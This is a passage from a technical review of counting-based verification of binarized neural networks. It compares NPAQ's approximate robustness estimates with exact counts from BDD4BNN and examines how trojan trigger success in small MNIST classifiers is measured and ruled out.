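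They tried two versions. In defence 1, they generated all the adversarial inputs before retraining the network on these and the original training set together. In defence 2, they generated new adversarial inputs during retraining and replaced half of each batch of training images with them. They saved each network after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and after five. This produced 16 hardened networks, which they tested on the same 30 images with up to two flips. The table gives the average number of adversarial inputs out of 5,051, with the test accuracy in brackets.

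| Architecture | Plain | Defence 1, epoch 1 | Defence 1, epoch 5 | Defence 2, epoch 1 | Defence 2, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 561 (76%) | 942 (82.23%) | 776 (84.04%) | 615 (82.61%) | 960 (81.88%) |
| 2 | 789 (79%) | 1,063 (79.55%) | 1,249 (77.10%) | 664 (81.76%) | 932 (78.73%) |
| 3 | 518 (80%) | 639 (84.12%) | 431 (85.23%) | 961 (82.97%) | 804 (82.94%) |
| 4 | 664 (88%) | 607 (88.15%) | 890 (88.31%) | 549 (88.85%) | 619 (85.75%) |

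In 11 of the 16 comparisons, the plain network has fewer adversarial inputs than the hardened one. Defence 1 improves on the plain network in two of its eight comparisons and defence 2 in three. Baluta and colleagues take this to confirm the earlier suggestion and find no significant difference between the two defences.

NPAQ's guarantee doesn't establish the order of any of these pairs. The largest gap is for architecture 3, where the estimates are 961 for defence 2 after one epoch and 518 for the plain network. They differ by a factor of 1.86, but the guarantee establishes the order only above a factor of 3.24. If the first estimate were too high by the permitted factor of 1.8 and the second too low by the same factor, the true values would be 534 and 932, and the hardened network would be more robust.

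Most of the comparisons would be conclusive if the errors were smaller. If every average were within 5% of the true value, a difference by a factor of about 1.10 would be enough to show which network in a pair is better. Thirteen of the 16 pairs exceed that factor, with the plain network better in ten and the hardened network in three. With errors of up to 10%, the required factor is 1.21. Nine pairs exceed it, and the plain network is better in all nine, although two pairs that favour the hardened network fall just short. So if the counter was about as accurate as in its earlier tests, the counts favour the plain networks on these 30 images.

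This result may not hold for adversarial training in general, because the 16 comparisons involve only four plain networks, each used four times. If the plain version of architecture 1 happened to be unusually robust, that alone could account for four of the 11 wins. Even if the comparisons were independent and either network were equally likely to win each one, the plain networks would win 11 or more about one time in ten. The result also varies by architecture: the plain network wins all four comparisons for architecture 1 and three of four for each of architectures 2 and 3, but only one of four for architecture 4, the largest and most accurate.

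The saved versions of each hardened network give a rough idea of how much such counts vary. Between the first and fifth epochs, the number of adversarial inputs rose in five of the eight training runs and fell in three. The largest change was for architecture 1 with defence 2, from 615 to 960, a factor of 1.56. Only four of the 16 gaps between plain and hardened networks are larger. Four more epochs of the same training can therefore change the count about as much as the choice between plain and adversarial training. Separating the effect of the defence from this variation would require training several networks of each kind.

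Hardened networks also had more training than plain ones, and most became more accurate. Architecture 1's accuracy rose by 6 to 8 percentage points, yet its number of adversarial inputs rose by 10% to 71%. This is another sign that the reference label was the network's own prediction. If it had been the true digit, higher accuracy should have lowered the count, unless the networks also became much more sensitive to flipped pixels.

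The defences may still have done what they were designed to do. Adversarial training uses inputs that a particular attack finds, and aims to make such attacks fail. The count gives equal weight to all 5,051 inputs, most of which the attack would never find. A defence could stop the few inputs that an attacker is likely to find from changing the label without lowering the average.

Baluta and colleagues suggest that the estimates can help a developer choose a network that is both accurate and robust, and they pick out architecture 4 with defence 2 after one epoch. It has the highest accuracy in the table, 88.85%, and 549 adversarial inputs. Architecture 3 with defence 1 after five epochs has only 431, but its accuracy is 85.23%. The choice between them depends on how harmful an ordinary error is compared with an unstable answer. It also depends on how much the developer trusts the counter,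 since the counts differ by a factor of only 1.27.

### Trying every input

For the networks Baluta and colleagues tested, a program can check every input in the perturbation region, although they justify approximate counting partly by describing the region as too large for this. The largest region, with exactly five flips in 100 pixels, contains 75,287,520 inputs. Their deepest network has 51,000 weights, so classifying one input takes about 1,000 word operations when the one-bit values are packed 64 to a machine word. One processor core can realistically perform a billion such operations per second, which is enough to test a million inputs per second and finish the whole region in 75 seconds. On the same kind of query, NPAQ failed to finish within 24 hours for 17 of 30 images.

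All 480 counts in the first table involve about 9.5 billion inputs, even if the program also includes every input closer than the stated distance. Checking them all would take less than three hours on one core. The counts for the 16 hardened networks involve only 2.4 million inputs, which would take a few seconds. The results would be exact, with no tolerance or failure probability, and would cover every image. They would show the fraction for each image and which plain networks had fewer adversarial inputs than their hardened versions on these 30 images. Classifying the original images too would show how many were misclassified before any perturbation. Baluta and colleagues have published the trained networks and the 30 images, so anyone can do this.

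Enumeration becomes impractical as images and perturbations grow. The table shows how many inputs lie at exactly the stated distance from a single image and how long one core would need to check them at a million inputs per second.

| Pixels | Flips | Inputs | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 75.3 million | 75 seconds |
| 100 | 7 | 16.0 billion | 4.4 hours |
| 100 | 10 | 17.3 trillion | 200 days |
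| 784 | 3 | 80.0 million | 80 seconds |
| 784 | 4 | 15.6 billion | 4.3 hours |
| 784 | 5 | 2.4 trillion | 28 days |

The last three rows are for MNIST images at their original size of 28 × 28 pixels. Going from 100 to 784 pixels makes the five-flip region about 32,000 times larger. A network with 784 inputs also takes longer to run, so the times in those rows are somewhat too low. A thousand cores could still finish the last row in about 40 minutes per image, but each additional flip multiplies the work by about 130.

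A counter could be useful for these larger regions despite its error bounds, because the size of NPAQ's formula depends mainly on the network and hardly on the number of inputs in the region. The 2019 experiments don't show that it works there. They include no robustness query on more than 100 pixels, and for architecture 4 the number of timeouts rose from none at two flips to one, four and then 17 as the region grew. NPAQ thus timed out on queries that a simple program could have answered in minutes. The same program would be impractical for the trojan and fairness queries, since it would need more than two million years to go through a set of 2⁶⁶ possible records.

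## Checking robustness estimates against exact counts

BDD4BNN, a 2021 tool by Zhang and colleagues, counts adversarial inputs exactly without testing them one at a time. When Zhang and colleagues used it to check NPAQ, more than a fifth of NPAQ's estimates fell outside the permitted range. Most of these misses, perhaps all, seem to come from a mismatch in the reference label. In a second comparison in 2023, which used matching labels, all the estimates fell within the range.

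### From a network to a diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that represents a Boolean function. Each node tests one variable, with one edge for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends in a leaf that gives the function's value. Paths that leave the same function of the remaining variables to evaluate share the rest of their nodes, which can keep the graph small.

The neuron from the first section, which is 1 when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, needs four nodes. The first tests x1. If x1 is 1, the second node tests x2 and one more 1 is needed. If x1 is 0, the third node tests x2 and two more are needed. Both can lead to the fourth node, which tests x3. Counting starts from the leaves. The x3 node leads to 1 for one of its two values. The x2 node for x1 = 1 covers three successful inputs, two with x2 = 1 (x3 is then free) and one with x2 = 0. The other x2 node covers one,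 for a correct total of four. In general, a test for at least k ones among n inputs needs k(n − k + 1) nodes, so a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs only 2,550.

The region around an image is a threshold condition too, because it limits the number of flipped bits. BDD4BNN builds a diagram for the region and then works through the network block by block. It joins the diagrams of the first block's neurons into one that links every input in the region to the block's outputs. From this it extracts the output patterns that the region can produce and builds the second block's diagram for those patterns only. After the last internal block, it adds the comparisons between class scores and removes the variables for the hidden neurons. For a digit recogniser, this produces ten diagrams, one for each label. The number of adversarial inputs is the size of the region minus the number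 of inputs in the reference label's diagram.

The restriction to possible patterns makes the method practical. Only 5,051 inputs lie within two flips of a 100-pixel image, so the first block can output at most 5,051 patterns, however many neurons it has. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) turned off the restriction for a network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, a diagram that had taken 0.42 seconds to build was still unfinished after eight hours (*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*).

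### When diagrams are faster than enumeration

For 100-pixel images, BDD4BNN is slower than a simple program that tries every input within four flips. There are about 4.1 million such inputs, so the program would take about four seconds at the million inputs per second assumed in the previous section. BDD4BNN took between 45 and 1,505 seconds on average, depending on the network.

With 784 pixels, BDD4BNN can be far faster than enumeration. At four flips, it took 6.4 seconds for a network with hidden layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50 neurons, while enumeration needs more than four hours. At six flips, BDD4BNN took four minutes, while enumeration would take about ten years.

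That network's first hidden layer has only 30 neurons, and width seems to matter more than depth. In the 2023 tests, Zhang and colleagues also tried 784-pixel images on a network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. At four flips, the runs for six of the ten images exceeded the eight-hour limit on one core.

Diagrams that cover every possible input are feasible only for very small networks. The diagram for a network with 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons took three hours to build and had 153 million nodes, and the one for a network with 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons wasn't completed. NPAQ's trojan and fairness queries cover even larger sets of inputs on wider networks. Neither paper checks them, so the exact counts test only NPAQ's robustness estimates.

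### The 2021 comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared the tools on four networks and ten images, one of each digit, with limits of two, three and four flips. They ran NPAQ with its usual ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. BDD4BNN finished all 120 counts and NPAQ finished 115. The table gives the average number of adversarial inputs and average time in seconds for the images NPAQ finished. The first three networks take 100 pixels and have the same layer sizes as architectures 1 to 3 in the previous section, and the last takes 784 pixels.

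| Hidden layers | Flips | NPAQ estimate | Exact count | NPAQ time | BDD4BNN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 875 | 1,806 | 271 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 3 | 39,587 | 65,054 | 920 | 22.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 1,023,798 | 1,501,691 | 3,862 | 662 |
| 50, 20 | 2 | 1,601 | 2,261 | 188 | 0.14 |
| 50, 20 | 3 | 66,562 | 64,372 | 396 | 1.96 |
| 50, 20 | 4 | 1,636,070 | 1,829,103 | 1,862 | 45 |
| 100, 50 | 2 | 1,214 | 1,406 | 363 | 1.99 |
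| 100, 50 | 3 | 51,464 | 42,901 | 3,764 | 63.3 |
| 100, 50 | 4 | 1,316,181 | 3,968,609 (wrong, see below) | 9,008 | 1,505 |
| 30, 50, 50, 50 | 2 | 12,083 | 28,736 | 3,831 | 5.52 |
| 30, 50, 50, 50 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4,634 | 5.68 |
| 30, 50, 50, 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7,979 | 6.38 |

BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster. For the 100-pixel networks, its advantage shrinks as the region grows and would probably disappear soon after four flips. At five flips, BDD4BNN needed almost five hours per image for the network with one layer of 100 and failed on one image. At six flips, it failed on all ten. In 2019, NPAQ had finished all 30 five-flip images for a network of that shape, although with a 24-hour limit.

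The zeros in the last two rows show that NPAQ tends to finish images with no adversarial inputs. At three and four flips, it finished eight of the ten images for this network, and none of the eight has an adversarial input. The other two, a 1 and a 5, both do. If a formula has no solutions, the counter can stop as soon as the SAT solver proves it, without splitting anything into cells. An average over only the finished images is then too low. This matters for the 2019 average for architecture 4 at five flips, which is also missing many images. The steep rise in that average suggested that NPAQ might be more likely to finish images with high fractions of adversarial inputs, the opposite of what happened here.

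### 89 out of 115

Of the 115 estimates, 89 (77.4%) were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count. Zhang and colleagues report that, of the rest, 19 were too high and 7 too low, and point out that 77.4% is below the promised 80%.

The shortfall is too small to show that the guarantee failed. If 115 independent estimates each had exactly an 80% chance of being within range, an average of 92 would be within range, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. The count would be 89 or lower more than a quarter of the time.

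But 80% is only a lower limit, and earlier tests of the counter had found typical errors of a few percent. Based on those tests, 26 errors of more than a factor of 1.8 would be far more than expected.

### The reference label again

The two tools probably measured different quantities. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues define an adversarial input as one whose label differs from the true digit. NPAQ instead compares the input's label with the network's own label for the original image, as the numbers in the previous section suggested and Zhang and colleagues confirm in their 2023 paper.

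The difference matters only for misclassified images, but the four networks misclassified four, six, three and one of the ten images, in the order of the table. Each misclassification affects three counts, one per distance, so up to 42 of the 120 counts could disagree even if both tools were perfect.

The appendix of the 2021 preprint lists, for two of the networks, how many inputs around each image receive each label, which makes it possible to test this explanation. For the image of a 5, the network with layers of 50 and 20 labels 4,721 of the inputs within two flips as 3, 293 as 5 and 37 as 8. If an input is adversarial when its label differs from the true digit, 4,758 of the 5,051 inputs are adversarial. If it is adversarial when its label differs from the one the network gives the original image, and that label is 3, as is very likely, only 330 are.

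The appendix doesn't give the networks' labels for the original images, but one can assume that each misclassified image has the most common wrong label among its neighbours within two flips. The exact counts can then be recalculated against the networks' own labels:

| Hidden layers | Flips | NPAQ estimate | Exact, against true digit | Exact, against likely own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 20 | 2 | 1,601 | 2,261 | 1,531 |
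| 50, 20 | 3 | 66,562 | 64,372 | 65,168 |
| 50, 20 | 4 | 1,636,070 | 1,829,103 | 1,603,318 |
| 30, 50, 50, 50 | 2 | 12,083 | 28,736 | 11,839 |

NPAQ's averages are 2% to 5% too high if robustness is measured against the labels the network probably gave the images, but one average is too low by more than half if the true digits are used instead. The assumed label is seriously in doubt only for the image of a 4, and using that image's second most common wrong label would change the averages by less than 6%.

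This recalculation also suggests that the paper reverses the directions of the misses. If NPAQ's estimates were close to the own-label counts, seven of the estimates for these two networks would be far too low by the true-digit standard. There must be an eighth for the network with one layer of 100, because its exact average at two flips is more than 1.8 times the estimate. That makes at least eight, more than the seven reported. The error rate in the 2021 paper is the exact count minus the estimate, divided by the estimate, so a large positive value means that the estimate was too low, but it could easily be misread as meaning too high.

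Other explanations fit less well. If NPAQ counted only the inputs at exactly the stated distance, it would leave out 101 of the 5,051 inputs within two flips, too few to explain a gap of 931 between two averages. A fault in NPAQ's encoding of the network could produce large errors, but they should also have appeared in the later comparison.

### The 2023 comparison

For the journal paper, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the tool as BNNQuanalyst and measured both tools against the network's own label. They used 30 images instead of ten and replaced the earlier network with one that had 784 pixel inputs and four hidden layers of 50 neurons each. NPAQ finished 294 of 360 counts within eight hours, and all 294 were within 20% of the exact count.

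The next table gives the new averages over the images that NPAQ finished, and the exact adversarial fraction. It omits the 784-pixel network at three and four flips, where NPAQ finished only seven and three images, respectively, all with a count of zero.

| Hidden layers | Flips | Images | NPAQ estimate | Exact count | NPAQ's error | Exact fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 30 | 887 | 882 | +0.6% | 17.5% |
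| 100 | 3 | 30 | 37,161 | 35,587 | +4.4% | 21.3% |
| 100 | 4 | 30 | 1,016,050 | 996,677 | +1.9% | 24.4% |
| 50, 20 | 2 | 30 | 907 | 884 | +2.6% | 17.5% |
| 50, 20 | 3 | 30 | 37,040 | 36,490 | +1.5% | 21.9% |
| 50, 20 | 4 | 30 | 1,127,424 | 1,093,783 | +3.1% | 26.8% |
| 100, 50 | 2 | 30 | 688 | 673 | +2.2% | 13.3% |
| 100, 50 | 3 | 30 | 35,744 | 33,915 | +5.4% | 20.3% |
| 100, 50 | 4 | 28 | 898,528 | 869,715 | +3.3% | 21.3% |
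| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 2 | 16 | 4,032 | 3,756 | +7.4% | 1.2% |

If a fifth of estimates missed by more than a factor of 1.8, there should have been about 59 misses among the 294. There were none, so the true rate is probably below about 1%, and chance can't explain the 26 misses of 2021. The journal paper notes the change of label but doesn't say that it caused the earlier misses, and the images changed as well. Still, the absence of misses and the recalculation above make the label by far the best explanation.

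All ten averages are slightly too high, as were the four in the recalculation, so the counter seems to have a small upward bias on these formulas. If the bias affects all networks alike, it has little effect on comparisons between them.

These results give more reason to trust the 2019 robustness estimates than their guarantee does. The errors in the new table are mostly below 5% and always below 10%. Errors of that size would be small enough to decide most of the earlier comparisons between plain and adversarially trained networks, for the images tested. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks or more than four flips, and they could compare the tools only where NPAQ finished counting.

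The exact counts can also be used to recheck which architecture has the fewest adversarial inputs. Among the three 100-pixel networks, the one with layers of 100 and 50 has the lowest average at every distance, as architecture 3 did in 2019 for two to four flips. The network with one layer of 100 and the one with layers of 50 and 20 are practically tied at two flips, whereas in 2019 architecture 2 had 41% more adversarial inputs than architecture 1 at that distance. The 2019 difference may therefore come from individual training runs.

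### An exact count that cannot be right

One figure in the 2021 table is impossible. For the network with layers of 100 and 50 and up to four flips, Zhang and colleagues report an exact average of 3,968,609 adversarial inputs, or 97.08% of the region. But they also calculate the distance within which at most 3% of inputs are adversarial, and for this network that distance is at least four flips for four of the ten images.

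The 97.08% is an average over the nine images that NPAQ finished, so at least three of them have an adversarial fraction of 3% or less. Even if every input around the other six were adversarial, the average could not exceed 68%, so the 97.08% must be wrong. The reported 201.5% gap between the exact count and NPAQ's estimate must be wrong too.

Zhang and colleagues left both numbers unchanged in the published conference version. The journal table has 21.3% for a network with the same layers and test accuracy. This figure replaces the old one but doesn't directly correct it, because the images and the reference label are different.

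### Which labels the errors receive

NPAQ returns one number for each formula, so counting the adversarial inputs for each of the nine wrong labels would take nine runs. BDD4BNN produces all ten class counts at once. These must add up to the number of inputs in the region, so readers can check them. The counts in the preprint's appendix for the network with layers of 50 and 20 do add up at two flips.

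The errors tend to concentrate on a few labels. For the network with layers of 100 and 50, Zhang and colleagues found that most adversarial inputs around a 0 are labeled 2, most around a 5 or a 9 are labeled 4, and most around an 8 are labeled 1. For six of the ten images, the 784-pixel network makes no errors within four flips. Around the other four, the network labels every error 3, 4 or 9.

Separate counts for each label matter when some errors are worse than others. For example, Zhang and colleagues say that mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable where mistaking a tree for a car is not. A total count does not distinguish between these errors. A count of zero for a label proves that no input in the region receives it, though a yes/no verifier could prove this too.

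The diagrams can also show which pixels affect the label. For the 784-pixel network and an image of a 0, Zhang and colleagues found that the label stays the same for all 2²⁸ (about 268 million) ways of filling the top row of 28 pixels.

### The largest safe distance

BDD4BNN can also calculate the largest number of flips at which the share of adversarial inputs stays within a chosen limit. It starts at three flips. If the share is over the limit, it lowers the number of flips by one at a time until the share is within the limit, and it can reuse the diagrams it has already built. Otherwise, it raises the number by one at a time and stops before the share exceeds the limit.

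With a limit of 0%, the result is the largest distance within which no attack can succeed. In the 2023 tests, this distance was zero for 18 of the 30 combinations of a 100-pixel network and an image, so flipping a single pixel could change the label. For the 784-pixel network, it ranged from one flip to at least six. The distances for the two sizes aren't directly comparable, because one flip changes a much smaller part of a 784-pixel image.

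The safe distance can be very different under a limit of 3%. For the network with layers of 100 and 50 and an image of a 1, it rises from two flips to at least five. An attacker could therefore change this label with three flips, but three random flips would rarely do so. For the 784-pixel network and an image of a 7, the safe distance is one flip under both limits.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the adversarial fraction doesn't always rise with distance. In an example from their appendix, the network with layers of 50 and 20 gives a label other than 4 to 74.5% of inputs within two flips of an image of a 4, 47.7% within three and 76.8% within four. The arithmetic of a BNN may explain this pattern. Each flip changes the sum in a first-layer neuron by exactly 2, so the sums possible after an odd number of flips differ from those possible after an even number. A neuron close to its threshold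 can therefore behave differently at odd and even distances. This would affect the fraction for the whole region because nearly all its inputs lie at the outermost distance.

With any limit above 0%, a step-by-step search can stop at a distance where the fraction of adversarial inputs exceeds the limit, even though the fraction may fall back within the limit at larger distances. A limit of 0% avoids this problem because an adversarial input within three flips is also within four, so the fraction can't return to 0%.

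### Learning the diagram instead

Before BDD4BNN, Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) compiled BNNs into decision diagrams in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*. Their algorithm learns the diagram while treating the network largely as a black box. It proposes a diagram, and a SAT solver checks whether the diagram agrees with the network on every input in the region. If not, the solver returns an input on which they differ, and the algorithm revises the diagram. This repeats until the two agree on every input in the region, so the final diagram is exact.

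The method is computationally demanding because it requires many checks. According to Zhang and colleagues, a diagram with n nodes takes n calls to the SAT solver and more than 6n² tests of single inputs. A diagram of 10,000 nodes would take 10,000 calls and over 600 million tests.

Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on a network from the 2019 work that has five hidden neurons and distinguishes 0s from 8s on 64 pixels. For the images within five pixel flips of a drawing of a smiling face, the learning method took 25,645 seconds, or about seven hours, and BNNQuanalyst took 0.09 seconds. Both methods are exact, so the comparison is only of speed. BNNQuanalyst has the advantage of knowing the weights, which lets it build each neuron's diagram directly.

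They also tried to build the diagrams from NPAQ's formulas, but no attempt finished within eight hours. The formulas contain hundreds of thousands of variables or more, and the structure of layers and neurons is hard to recover from them.

### Certified counts

A bug in the counting software can make an exact or approximate count wrong. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Myreen, Meel and co-authors, 2025) presents an approximate counter that writes a proof of its work. A separate program checks the proof, so a user has to trust the checker but not the much more complicated counter.

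Their counter handles the neurons' threshold tests directly, without first translating them into the long lists of clauses that NPAQ uses. On a set of robustness queries, they obtained fully certified counts for 86% of the queries, compared with 4% for the best existing method, and counted 218 times faster than a baseline that works on clauses. Certification had previously required so much computation that it was hardly usable for BNNs.

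A certificate shows that the counter calculated correctly for the formula it received. The result is still an estimate with a tolerance ε, and even an error-free run can land outside that tolerance with probability up to δ. Certifying each count also wouldn't catch a mistake in averaging the counts, which may be how the 97.08% arose.

A certificate also does not show that the formula expresses the user's intended question. For the image of a 5 discussed above, one tool could return a certified count of about 330 adversarial inputs and another a count of 4,758. Both would be correct, because one measures against the network's own label and the other against the true digit.

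## Trojans: how often a planted trigger succeeds

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network. The network handles ordinary inputs normally but tends to return a label chosen by the attacker, the target label, when an input carries a particular pattern, the trigger. Baluta and colleagues measured how well triggers work in BNNs in two ways. Test-set trigger success is the share of test images that receive the target label once the trigger is added. Counted trigger success is the same share among all possible images that carry the trigger. In one network, the trigger worked on 77.70% of test images but on only 0.19% of all possible images carrying it.

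### The 2019 experiment

Baluta and colleagues planted trojans in 20 networks, one for each combination of the four architectures used for robustness and five target labels (0, 1, 4, 5 and 9). Their method, adapted from an earlier attack on networks with real-valued weights, retrains a network to return the target label for images with the trigger and the correct label for ordinary images. They saved each network after 1, 10 and 30 epochs of retraining and wrote one formula for each of the 60 saved versions.

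Each formula covers 2⁹⁶ images (about 8 × 10²⁸), so the trigger must fix four of the 100 pixels. The percentages must be relative to these 2⁹⁶ images, because many exceed 6.25% (1/16), the highest value possible if the denominator were all 2¹⁰⁰ images. Baluta and colleagues describe the denominator as "the size of input space", which could mean either set.

NPAQ finished 55 of the 60 counts. All five timeouts were for architecture 4, the deepest, and four were for versions saved after one epoch. The table shows results for six of the 20 networks. Each cell gives test-set success first, then counted success.

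| Architecture | Target label | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.75% / 39.06% | 72.90% / 13.67% | 68.47% / 5.76% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.49% / 42.97% | 74.20% / 70.31% | 67.63% / 42.97% |
| 1 | 9 | 53.67% / 2.29% | 61.85% / 12.11% | 77.70% / 0.19% |
| 3 | 5 | 63.11% / 26.56% | 71.92% / 19.92% | 79.23% / 18.75% |
| 4 | 1 | 8.57% / timeout | 54.39% / timeout | 78.10% / 0.87% |
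| 4 | 5 | 8.83% / 19.92% | 8.44% / 13.67% | 11.96% / 25.39% |

The decimals are meaningful for test-set success, which is a tally over a set of images, but not for counted success, where each estimate is a small number divided by a power of two. This is why 42.97% appears twice in the second row, after 1 and 30 epochs. The true counts almost certainly differ, but both estimates came out as 55/128, and the nearest fractions with that denominator are 42.19% and 43.75%. The permitted error is much larger than the gaps between these fractions. With the usual ε of 0.8, the true value behind 42.97% could be from 24% to 77%.

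Even so, the counter's tolerance can't explain most of the gap between the two measures. Counted success is lower than test-set success in 51 of the 55 cases. In 45 of those, counted success would still be lower if its true value were 1.8 times the estimate. Each estimate has a guaranteed 80% chance of being within tolerance.

The two measures also change differently during retraining. For the 15 networks with architectures 1 to 3, where NPAQ finished every count, average test-set success rose from 40% after one epoch to 56% after ten and 60% after 30. Average counted success rose from 15% to 18%, then fell to 9%. Between epochs 10 and 30, the share of stamped test images given the target label rose in nine networks while the share of all images with the trigger given that label fell, and no network showed the opposite change.

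### Choosing the best version

An attacker who can save several versions of a network will want to keep the one in which the trigger works best. Baluta and colleagues found that the same version ranked best on both measures for only ten of the 20 networks. If the two rankings were unrelated and every version were equally likely to come first, about seven networks would match, so ten is only slightly better than chance. One of the ten matches was also automatic, because NPAQ finished the count for only the last version of architecture 4 with target 1.

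Baluta and colleagues conclude from this that an attack tuned for test-set success will fail on most inputs outside the test distribution. The low percentages are better evidence for that conclusion, because two measures can disagree about which version is best even when the trigger works well by both. In 49 of the 55 cases, the trigger fails on more than half of all images that carry it, even if the true percentage is at the top of the permitted range.

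### What a yes/no verifier would have returned

A yes/no verifier could check whether any image with the trigger receives the target label, and whether any receives a different one. Both answers would be "yes" for all 60 versions, including the five on which NPAQ timed out, because test-set success was always between 8.44% and 83.18%.

As in the three-input example, these yes/no answers would probably not even distinguish a network with a trojan from an untouched one. The counts range from 0.15% to 70.31%, so they provide information that the yes/no answers lack.

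### Nearly all the images are noise

NPAQ gives all 2⁹⁶ images equal weight, and nearly all of them look like static. Suppose we stamped the trigger on all 70,000 MNIST images and added every image that differs from one of them in up to five of the 96 free pixels. This collection would contain at most about 4.5 trillion images, less than one part in 10¹⁶ of the set that NPAQ counts over. The reported percentage would be the same whether the trigger worked on every image in the collection or on none of them.

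The attack can work on digits even when the count is as low as 0.19%. The network with that count gives the target label to 77.70% of stamped test images, a rate that matters to an attacker who wants it to misread digits. The low count shows that this behaviour does not extend to arbitrary images. The network may have learned to respond to the trigger only when it appears with something like a pen stroke, which would also explain why counted success tends to fall late in retraining.

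A defender who tests a suspected trigger by stamping it on random noise would see the target label about once in 500 tries for this network, and might wrongly conclude that the trigger is harmless. For architecture 1 with target 1 after ten epochs, the same test would produce the target label about 70% of the time.

A count that gave more weight to realistic images would be more useful for judging the attack itself. In her 2023 thesis, Baluta writes that this "remains difficult" because tools for weighted counting can't handle such formulas. The thesis repeats the trojan results unchanged.

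### The missing baseline

Baluta and colleagues do not report how often the networks gave the target label to images with the trigger before the trojan was planted, so we can't tell how much of the counted success is due to the trojan. Even a network without a trojan has to give some label to images that look like static, and that may often be the target label.

In the network with architecture 4 and target 5, the trigger probably had little or no effect on digits. Test-set success is only 8% to 12%, and about 9% of MNIST's test images are fives. If the test set included those images, a network that recognised most fives and ignored the trigger would score about as well. Baluta and colleagues don't mention leaving out images of the target digit, whereas *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) measures success only on images from other classes. Counted success is higher than test-set success in all three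 versions, at 14% to 25%, but it may only reflect how often the network labels static as 5.

Including images of the target digit matters much less when test-set success is high. If the 77.70% for target 9 includes the nines (about 10% of the test images) and all of them keep their label, the trigger works on about 75% of the other digits.

Averages for each target label also suggest that how the networks classify images of static strongly affects the measured trojan success rate. The next table includes only the versions for which NPAQ finished the count, so both averages cover the same networks.

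| Target label | Versions | Average test-set success | Average counted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 51.2% | 24.2% |
| 5 | 12 | 43.9% | 19.7% |
| 0 | 11 | 54.5% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 11 | 57.5% | 5.4% |
| 9 | 11 | 50.0% | 3.2% |

On test images, the triggers work about equally well for all five labels. Over all possible images, average success is more than seven times as high for label 1 as for label 9. For each of architectures 1 to 3, label 9 has the lowest average counted success and label 4 the second lowest. BNNs trained on these digits may rarely label random noise as 4 or 9, with or without a trojan, or the triggers for different labels may differ in how well they work on noise. Counts for the untouched networks would show which explanation is right.

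The 55 counts average 12.8%, which is not much higher than one would expect without any trojan. Each image gets one label, so the ten labels' shares of the images with the trigger add up to 100% and average 10%. Baluta and colleagues tested only five labels, whose average share in an untouched network could be anywhere between zero and 20%. As a group, the counts are therefore compatible with triggers that have no effect on static, although a few individual networks may well be exceptions.

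A baseline could change how we read a single result. The next table combines two of the reported values with invented values for the same network before the attack.

| Network | Counted success after planting | Invented value before planting | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture 1, target 1, epoch 10 | 70.31% | 68% | The attack made almost no difference on static |
| Architecture 1, target 1, epoch 10 | 70.31% | 5% | The attack gave at least 65% of the images a new label |
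| Architecture 1, target 9, epoch 30 | 0.19% | 0.001% | The attack made the target label 190 times as common, though still rare |
| Architecture 1, target 9, epoch 30 | 0.19% | 10% | The attack made the target label much rarer on static |

In the last case, the attack would have reduced the target label's share of static while changing the labels of most digits. This is possible because retraining uses images of digits and doesn't directly control how the network labels static.

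A complete comparison would also need to measure how often the network with the trojan returns the target label when the four pixels contain a different pattern. Retraining could make label 1 more common on all static, with or without the trigger. Comparison with the count before planting would then make the trigger look effective even though the four pixels made no difference. Baluta and colleagues could have obtained the count before planting with 20 more formulas, one for each combination of architecture and target label, and the count for a different pattern with one more formula for each saved version.

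Some of these comparisons would need a tighter tolerance. At ε = 0.8, the guarantee can confirm a rise only if the rate grows by a factor of at least 3.24. The invented rise from 5% to 70% is large enough, but a rise from 40% to 70% is only a factor of 1.75.

For architecture 1 with target 1, the trigger succeeds on 74.20% of test images and 70.31% of all images after ten epochs. These rates could come from a trojan that works on most images, or from a network that labels most images as 1 with or without the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images would help rule out the second explanation, but Baluta and colleagues don't report it for the networks with trojans.

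In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) planted a trigger in 45 small digit recognisers. Some of the networks gave the target label to every image, so their triggers would have a simple success rate of 100%. Pham and Sun excluded images that a network already gave the target label before the trigger was added, which left no images to attack in those networks.

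### Checking every trigger on real images

NPAQ takes one known trigger and counts over all images. Someone who receives a network from an untrusted source doesn't know the trigger but does know roughly what the images will look like. Pham and Sun therefore check whether any trigger of a given size reaches a chosen success rate on test images. They use ordinary networks with real-valued weights, 28 × 28 greyscale images and 3 × 3 pixel triggers.

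The method combines proofs about small groups of images with a statistical test. Suppose that some trigger works on 90% of the images. The probability that it works on all of five randomly drawn images is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. So at most about 41% of such groups can have no trigger that works on all five images. The tool draws many groups of five and tries to prove for each group that no such trigger exists. To do this, it calculates limits on the network's outputs for all possible values of the trigger's pixels, at every position in the image. If it succeeds for clearly more than 41% of the groups, there is strong statistical evidence against a trigger that works on 90% of the images. For one network and target label 0, this took 95 groups.

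Pham and Sun tested six networks trained on clean data, with ten target labels each. Using groups of five images, they ruled out a trigger with a 90% success rate for all ten labels in three networks and for nine labels in a fourth. Many of the other checks ran out of time, and ruling out a trigger with an 80% success rate was harder. A failed proof does not show that a trigger exists, because the limits on the outputs are approximate.

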